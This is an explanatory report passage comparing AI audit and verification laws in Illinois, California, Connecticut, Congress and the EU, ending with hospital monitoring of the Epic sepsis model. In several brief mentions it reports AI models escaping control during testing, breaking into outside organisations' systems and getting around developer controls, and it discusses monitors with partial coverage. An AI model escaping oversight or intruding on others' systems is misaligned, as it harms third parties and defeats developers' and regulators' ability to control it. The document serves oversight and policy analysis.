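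Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without an audit, though it would still have to publish a basic report with each new model.

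A company must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed one section of the act, and doesn't have to test any model. That section requires the company to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from its internal use of AI. The company must also follow the framework and avoid materially false or misleading statements about its safety work.

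Suppose a company promises in its framework that monitors will read everything its internal agents do, but the auditor finds in the records that the monitors covered only 60% of agent activity from March to May. The auditor would have to report this as a material deviation and explain it. If the company had promised only to monitor agents "where appropriate", the same records might show no deviation. The act lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so companies have a reason to promise less.

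The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power.

The audit does not cover some of the company's other duties, because they are in different sections of the act. For example, companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and must not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to managers or to state or federal officials. The act does not list auditors among the people to whom staff can safely report. This is a serious omission after October's dismissals at OpenAI, because an employee who told an auditor about a switched-off monitor would need some other legal protection.

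Illinois does not license auditors. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which frontier AI evaluation still largely lacks. The company can choose its auditor, rehire the same one indefinitely, and pay it as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, a term the act doesn't define. The rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but lawyers could argue about whether it also excludes a major customer of the developer, such as Accenture.

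The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This is less than Charnock and colleagues mean by embedded assessment, because the act doesn't expressly entitle auditors to interview employees or test a monitoring system by attacking it, and they may visit only once a year.

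Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary of the findings. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may withhold the same kinds of material. The act does exempt officials' unredacted copies from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is better in this respect, because the board-level safety committee always receives the unredacted findings.

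A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the act does not let officials block a model because of a bad audit. A published finding that a company broke its safety promises would probably worry its customers and investors more than the fine.

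### Reports on internal use every three months

Developers also report to state officials between audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must do this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Illinois copied this duty and added that its agency must agree, but it is unclear from the wording whether the agency can reject the schedule itself or only the updates.

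These summaries could show officials how risks change over time, including risks from models that a company never releases. But the law doesn't require developers to use the same measures each quarter, so officials may be unable to compare one summary with the next. Only staff who need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

California does not require an outsider to check what the developer sends. Illinois puts the duty to send summaries in the section of its law that auditors check, so an auditor must confirm that the company sent them. The auditor could also compare the summaries with the full assessments and catch omissions like the one METR found in Anthropic's public statement about the pace of its research.

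### California's optional verifiers

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The final text of one, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading about this law.

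California's SB 813 lets the state designate private bodies as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for removing a designation. Applicants must explain the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of a system in operation, employ people with enough expertise, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. Grounds for losing the designation include false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

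Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding. The report doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about any AI system, so the state could know a lot about its verifiers but little about the products they verify.

Companies still have some reason to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Earlier drafts offered developers much more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave them civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. A later digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a narrower protection, a presumption of reasonable care that the injured person could try to rebut. Either version would have encouraged developers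 to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

By mid-2026 legislators had replaced that plan with a state commission. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the commission would write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for systems that did substantially better. Legislators dropped the commission and its standards on 24 August. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change in a letter but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. The sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the bill as a voluntary, flexible framework.

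Removing the legal protection improved the bill, because a company should not be able to buy that protection from a certifier it chooses. However, removing the standards was a loss, because two designated IVOs may now use different methods on similar systems, leaving buyers unable to compare the results. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, but it doesn't have to turn their work into a minimum standard for AI systems.

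The companion law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors must describe their services, methods and certifications, but they don't have to pass a test. The register will therefore help companies identify auditors more than judge their quality.

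The register is partly preparation for laws that California has not yet passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. The agency expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets the agency charge registration fees.

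AB 1405 sets more detailed independence rules than Illinois does. An auditor may not have any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, a condition that Accenture would struggle to meet if it audited Anthropic. Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. The rules on auditors leaving to work for the company are weaker. An individual may not negotiate for a job there while working on its audit, but may accept one the day after that work ends. An earlier version of the bill banned such moves for 12 months, similar to the ban for senior bank examiners.

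Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules in place of most of these requirements. Those rules are well tested, but a firm can comply with them and still know little about AI. Every auditor's report has to state what the auditor did not assess and which evidence it could not get. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls. SB 813's history is consistent with that. The bill first proposed legal protection for certified models, then a state commission, and then an optional designation, all within about 17 months.

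Connecticut and Virginia have taken smaller steps (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). In May 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot under which the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI systems against its own risk standards. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia's law, from April, asks a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful.

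| Law | Must a company hire an outsider? | Who approves the outsider? | What does the outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody, though the act sets qualifications | The company's compliance with its safety duties |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | Risks of an AI system or model |
| California AB 1405 | No | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law |
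| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Department of Consumer Protection | An AI system, against state risk standards |

### What a verifier's finding covers

An IVO's approval is useful only if people know what it applies to. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every finding should have an **evaluation boundary**, a written description of what the verifier assessed and under which conditions. It covers:

- the version of the system and any important components or connected software
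- its purpose, its permitted and excluded uses, and where it operates
- who uses it, whom it affects, and which decisions people still make
- the data and tools that influence its results
- the safeguards the verifier examined
- anything the verifier left out, and how this limits the conclusion

Suppose an employer uses version 4 of an AI model to rank applications for warehouse jobs, and a recruiter reads every application before rejecting anyone. In January an IVO examines this arrangement and finds that it meets the state's criteria. The finding would cover only some later uses.

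| What happens next | Does January's finding still apply? |
|---|---|
| More people apply for the same jobs | Yes, if the number is within the conditions the IVO recorded |
| The developer replaces version 4 with version 5 | Not until the IVO has reviewed the new version |
| The recruiter stops reading low-ranked applications | No, because a person no longer makes the decision |
| The employer uses the model to choose whom to promote | No, because this is a different use |
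| Another employer buys the same product | No, because its staff, applicants and procedures are different |

The finding also would not cover an employee's use of the same model to draft emails, though that use probably wouldn't need an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues say the need for verification depends on how severe and reversible the potential harm is, how independently the system acts, and whether people can challenge its decisions. They think a developer's own tests or an industry's existing rules will sometimes be enough.

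This boundary makes it much harder for a company to advertise an old approval for a new product, but it would be expensive to maintain at a frontier developer, where a finding about an internal agent could lapse before the verifier finished writing it up. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after a system enters use, drawing on records of incidents and real-world performance. This would reduce the problem but require a long-term relationship between the verifier and the company.

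Illinois's audit concerns a company's compliance with its duties, so a new model doesn't make last year's findings about the company wrong. But a clean audit is not evidence that a particular model is safe, especially if the company promised very little in its framework.

The IVO proposal also deals with access disputes more firmly than either state does. Before testing starts, the verifier lists the evidence it needs, and the body that oversees IVOs checks that the request is proportionate. If the company objects, it suggests an alternative, and an independent arbitration authority makes a binding decision. Transluce has no such authority in its work at OpenAI. The proposal also lets an IVO report that it had insufficient evidence, so that a company can't pass by withholding records.

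The proposal is weaker on publication. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the boundary, the overall result and its limitations. This would help a regulator but give outside scientists much less to check than METR's published reviews do.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Illinois and California both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition would not cover a hiring system that unfairly rejected 100,000 people.

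Kalkar and colleagues object that laws built around such risks and around frontier companies neglect harms that already happen more often. They argue that legislators have confused whom to evaluate with who needs the results. An employer or public agency that uses an AI model needs to know how the model performs in its own workplace, and the developer's safety framework may include little information about this. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

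They also worry that evaluators will develop methods and skills suited mainly to developers' concerns. Many evaluators already share social circles with frontier developers' staff and think similarly about AI risks, so a law that gives them all the mandatory work could strengthen that tendency. The objection is a good one, even though all four of the paper's writers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and organisations like theirs would probably benefit from a broader market for evaluation.

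Of these four states, only Illinois mandates an audit, and that audit focuses on frontier companies and catastrophes. California's SB 813 allows IVOs to assess any AI system, and Connecticut's pilot concerns systems in use, but neither state requires anyone to undergo verification.

The California Legislature explained that focus in SB 53. It cited the danger of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later, which could require another law.

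There are also practical reasons to start with frontier developers. Only a few companies are covered, while auditing every organisation that uses AI would take far more qualified evaluators than exist. Frontier AI could also cause harm that can't be reversed, such as a pandemic, whereas an unfair hiring decision can sometimes be corrected. Employment law already covers some everyday harms, but legislators had few rules for an AI agent that gets around its developer's controls.

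These arguments justify beginning with a small group of companies, but not limiting audits to that group. An employer also learns little about its own hiring system from a frontier audit. States could keep compulsory audits for the largest developers and require those developers to share relevant technical information with verifiers of high-risk products. Kalkar and colleagues propose this duty because an employer using somebody else's model rarely has that information.

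### Three proposals in Congress

Federal legislators initially considered national IVO licensing in a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft proposed audits every six months by IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct and overridden some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act followed in July with bipartisan support. As introduced, it would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department, to verify that they were reducing catastrophic risks.

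By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. None is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike June's draft, none would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the regulator block a dangerous model. Evaluations would therefore have greater consequences than under Illinois's law, where officials can only seek a fine. Without binding standards, however, developers would know less in advance about what they must do, and much would depend on which models the regulator judges dangerous.

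Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A developer could then no longer decide on its own to release a model after a bad evaluation. But approval at release, like a pre-release test, would come too late to prevent harm during internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the system of resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whether or not developers invited them. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would presumably help a company in Hugging Face's position recover its losses. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

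A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following federal rules instead, if the state has designated those rules as substantially equivalent or stricter and they include independent audits. A federal law that only required companies to report on themselves would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. Even if the next Congress passed the bill immediately, they would not start until about July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

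## External evaluators and continuous checks under European law

The European Union already has some of the powers that members of the US Congress are proposing. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand access to a model and examine it. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

These powers come from the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause harm across society. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and they may be quite simple.

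### When a developer must bring in outsiders

The act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them but gives little detail. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should do in practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

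A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. The assessment covers at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The company's own team evaluates the model for each one. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must do so too, with two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has either passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous.
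- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception shouldn't help a company release its most capable model yet, because that model would normally score higher than its predecessors. The second is easier to abuse, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a company that offered poor terms could truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. But the company would have to justify the exception to the AI Office, which could ask about the terms.

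Under the Code, evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and can reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's criteria are similarly worded, so Accenture's independence as both evaluator and major customer would be just as arguable under the Code.

External evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, a big improvement on the week or less that some evaluators have had. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice.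 The Code also gives evaluators no express right to interview staff or attack the company's internal monitors, so what it requires falls short of embedded assessment.

The AI Office receives the developer's report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim version. The developer may redact only what national security law requires. It must attach any available reports from the external evaluators, subject to confidentiality. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of the raw evidence. The public gets at most a summary that omits sensitive commercial information.

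### Assessment after release

Signatories must also keep assessing a model after its release. They run lighter evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a set period or amount of training. These can be automated and don't require an external evaluator.

A developer must update its report if its case for the model's safety weakens materially, for example because the model gains new tools or is involved in a serious incident. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one is due within a month, or the model is similarly safe. Each update relies on a full assessment, so the external-evaluator rule applies again, although the company can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The six-month rule may matter less than it seems, since frontier developers often replace their best model sooner.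 Developers can also change the tests between reports, which would make trends harder to follow.

A separate provision helps researchers the company has not hired. The code by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The similarly-safe exception applies too. The company must publish its selection criteria and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These publication terms are better than those Transluce accepted from OpenAI, but they cover only models on the market, whereas Transluce can examine an unreleased one.

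Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

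Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a reporting duty works only if somebody is looking for incidents. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, so even a five-day deadline would have produced a report about seven months after the event.

### What the AI Office can do itself

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on evaluators that developers choose. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to do so after consulting a board of member states' representatives. If the documents it has requested from a developer are insufficient, the office can check whether the developer is complying with the act. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. In either case, it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

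The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex, members of the scientific panel must be independent of all AI providers, and Commission rules set their pay. Developers therefore neither choose nor pay them. None of the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI offers that much independence.

Another regulation, in force since 10 August, governs these evaluations. When the Commission demands access, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The law firm CMS noted that the draft allowed the Commission to demand source code, model weights and access to the computers hosting the model.

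Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can restrict a model's market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million, while the largest penalty under Illinois's audit law is $3 million per violation. Staffing is a weakness, however, as the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

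So far the Commission has used only its mildest power, the request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release.

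In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

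On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That reply suggests the AI Office has not yet evaluated a model itself over these incidents.

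The companies may have a legal defence, because the act exempts research and the models escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the act applies to such research. The Commission seems to have a stronger case over the OpenAI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than over those that ran on the unreleased research model. If the exemption covers both, European law will leave a gap in checks on internal use, as pre-release tests do.

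Critics also think the AI Office depends too much on what developers tell it. An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even good access won't reveal why a company considered an evaluation conclusive or decided to stop testing, because it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare without dictating what they choose.

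Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, and the AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Either could lead to resident inspectors, which the act does not currently provide for.

### Monitoring high-risk systems

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

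Once the rules apply, Article 72 will require a company that supplies a high-risk system, such as a program sold to schools for marking essays, to monitor it for as long as people use it.

1. **Plan.** Before selling the program, the company writes a monitoring plan and includes it in the program's technical documentation.
2. **Data collection.** It actively gathers evidence of how the program performs, from schools, automatic logs and other sources. Waiting for complaints is not enough.
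3. **Analysis.** It checks whether the program still meets the act's requirements, for instance on accuracy and human oversight.
4. **Correction.** If the program no longer complies, the company must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell the schools.
5. **Report.** It reports serious incidents to the national authority, usually within 15 days. Wrong marks alone would probably not qualify, but they might if they amounted to unlawful discrimination.

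The supplier carries out all five steps. For most of the listed uses, it also assesses the product itself before sale. National authorities can demand the records later, but the act doesn't require routine visits from an outside evaluator. A supplier that collects little data may honestly find few problems.

### From a legal requirement to an automatic check

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, offers a more systematic way to do this monitoring. Its method, CABCA, replaces the occasional audit with repeated automatic measurement. Companies can choose whether to use it.

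A company first lists the requirements that apply to its system, then turns each one into something that software can measure. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The supplier of the essay-marking program might handle it like this:

| Step | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Risk | Identifies a way to fail: the program may misjudge essays when exam questions change |
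| Metric | Measures how often the program is more than one grade away from an examiner who hasn't seen its mark |
| Threshold | Allows at most 5% of essays in a random monthly sample of 400 |
| Automatic check | Has software compare the marks every month and after every update, then record whether the program passes |
| Outside review | Lets an auditor read the results and evidence through a secure connection |

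In April the program is off by more than one grade on 27 of the 400 essays (6.75%), and it fails. The supplier corrects it, and in May it is off by that much on only 14 essays (3.5%). An auditor can see both results and confirm that the correction worked. A yearly certificate issued in January would have stayed valid throughout.

Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that outside review is optional because suppliers may assess themselves. Certification bodies can also use the evidence from continuous checks, so that a certificate reflects the system's current performance. Little is known yet about how well this works in ordinary commercial use. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tested the method as a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images.

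CABCA suits problems that somebody has foreseen and can count, such as falling accuracy, leaks of personal data or a safeguard that stops running. Choosing a threshold is harder, because the act doesn't say what error rate is appropriate. The supplier chose 5% here. Even a program with a true error rate of 4.5% would exceed that limit by chance about one month in four, and a supplier tired of false alarms might raise it.

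Suppose the June sample includes 40 essays by pupils writing in their second language. The program is more than one grade out on 10 of those, but on only 8 of the other 360. The total is 18 out of 400, or 4.5%, so the program passes, even though it misjudges a quarter of the second-language essays. The software would raise an alarm only if somebody had decided to measure that group separately. It would also not detect a harm that doesn't appear in the marks, such as pupils writing duller essays because the program gives those higher marks.

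An outside auditor might not notice either problem, because under CABCA the supplier normally chooses the measures and runs the software that collects the evidence. An auditor who only reads the results will miss the same problems as the supplier. To find other harms, auditors would need to choose some measures themselves, read a sample of the essays, and talk to pupils and teachers.

The same applies to a frontier developer's safeguards. An automatic count of unfiltered conversations could have shown within a day that Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons were off for contractors, but only if the count had included contractors' conversations.

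## Monitoring AI in hospitals after it is installed

A hospital that installs an AI tool can check the supplier's claims for itself, because it keeps records of what later happened to its patients. Few other users of AI have such good evidence. The best-known example of why these checks are needed is a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals installed before any outsider had published a test of it.

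### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the score needed to trigger an alert, so a hospital also needs to know the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases the model flags) and the share of alerts that are correct.

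*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper by Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the model's sensitivity was 33% and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them, miss 47, and raise false alarms for roughly 160 other patients. Doctors hadn't recognised how often the model was wrong in everyday use because they see alerts one patient at a time, and a missed case produces no alert.

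Epic's figures had some basis. They were a confidence interval from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions, which helps it score well on patients whose doctors already suspect an infection and so least need the alert.

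Results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The meta-analysis found an average of 0.65 and attributed nearly all the variation to real differences between sites, so a good result at one hospital was poor evidence that another would get one.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, built from many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 visits to four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently in the background. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old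 version.

This is a clear improvement, but some of its limits show up only in a hospital's own data. Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. The researchers also had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients, who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score then. All four health systems had adjusted the model beforehand, so the study can't show how well the unadjusted model works.

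By August 2025, six months before this first test across several health systems came out, 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### How a hospital organises the work

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's programme for monitoring system integrity, performance and impact. For a sepsis alarm, an integrity check might reveal that laboratory results had stopped reaching the model. A performance check would count missed cases and false alarms. An impact check would measure whether patients get antibiotics sooner or die less often since the alarm was installed. A tool can pass the first two checks and fail the third if, for instance, nurses have learned to ignore it. Stanford's framework also requires staff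 to take specific actions when a system fails.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some hospitals give each tool three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends one named clinical owner and a committee that approves the tool and its monitoring plan. A single owner seems safer, since three people can each assume that another is monitoring the tool. The supplier may send updates, but the hospital remains responsible and should keep its own record of which version is running. The tool should be reviewed again when its version or the way staff use it changes, as with the evaluation boundary proposed for licensed verifiers.

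Before a tool goes live, the hospital can run it in silent mode, where it makes predictions that staff don't see. The guide *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) recommends this because it shows how many alerts the tool would produce. Once the tool is live, staff need a log of each prediction, with the time, the version, the score, whether anyone saw an alert and what they did. The guide treats frequent overrides as an early warning that either the tool is inaccurate and staff have noticed, or it is accurate but presents its advice badly.

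Staff then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors ordered a culture and gave repeated antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsened around the same time. They discarded all scores recorded after that point. The model's measured accuracy still depends on what counts as a correct prediction. At Michigan, 13% of the patients the model flagged later developed sepsis during their stay, but only 2% of individual high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours.

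Treatment makes it harder to match alerts to outcomes. If a nurse responds to an alert and antibiotics stop the infection before it becomes sepsis, the alert will count as a false alarm, so a tool that prevents illness can look inaccurate. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem. An alert can also make the tool look better than it is by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after installation, which is reassuring, but the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

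*Evaluation and Monitoring* advises hospitals to decide in advance what would make them withdraw a tool. If the tool's results cross a preset limit, a governance body decides whether to repair or retire it. A committee that meets monthly can't respond quickly enough when an alarm breaks overnight, so the clinical owner should be able to suspend the tool immediately. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that switching a tool off becomes harder once staff have lost the skills it replaced. They want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI.

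### How many hospitals do this, and what US rules require

In a survey reported by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 79% of American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installing them. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% didn't know. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey and reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitor their models, but this appears to be the figure for all or most models.

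The survey can't show how good the monitoring is. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through their chief information officer. A brief look at a dashboard once a year could count as monitoring. About three-quarters said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation, which may mean thorough oversight or confusion about who is in charge. The share of hospitals checking all or most models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year, which suggests some progress.

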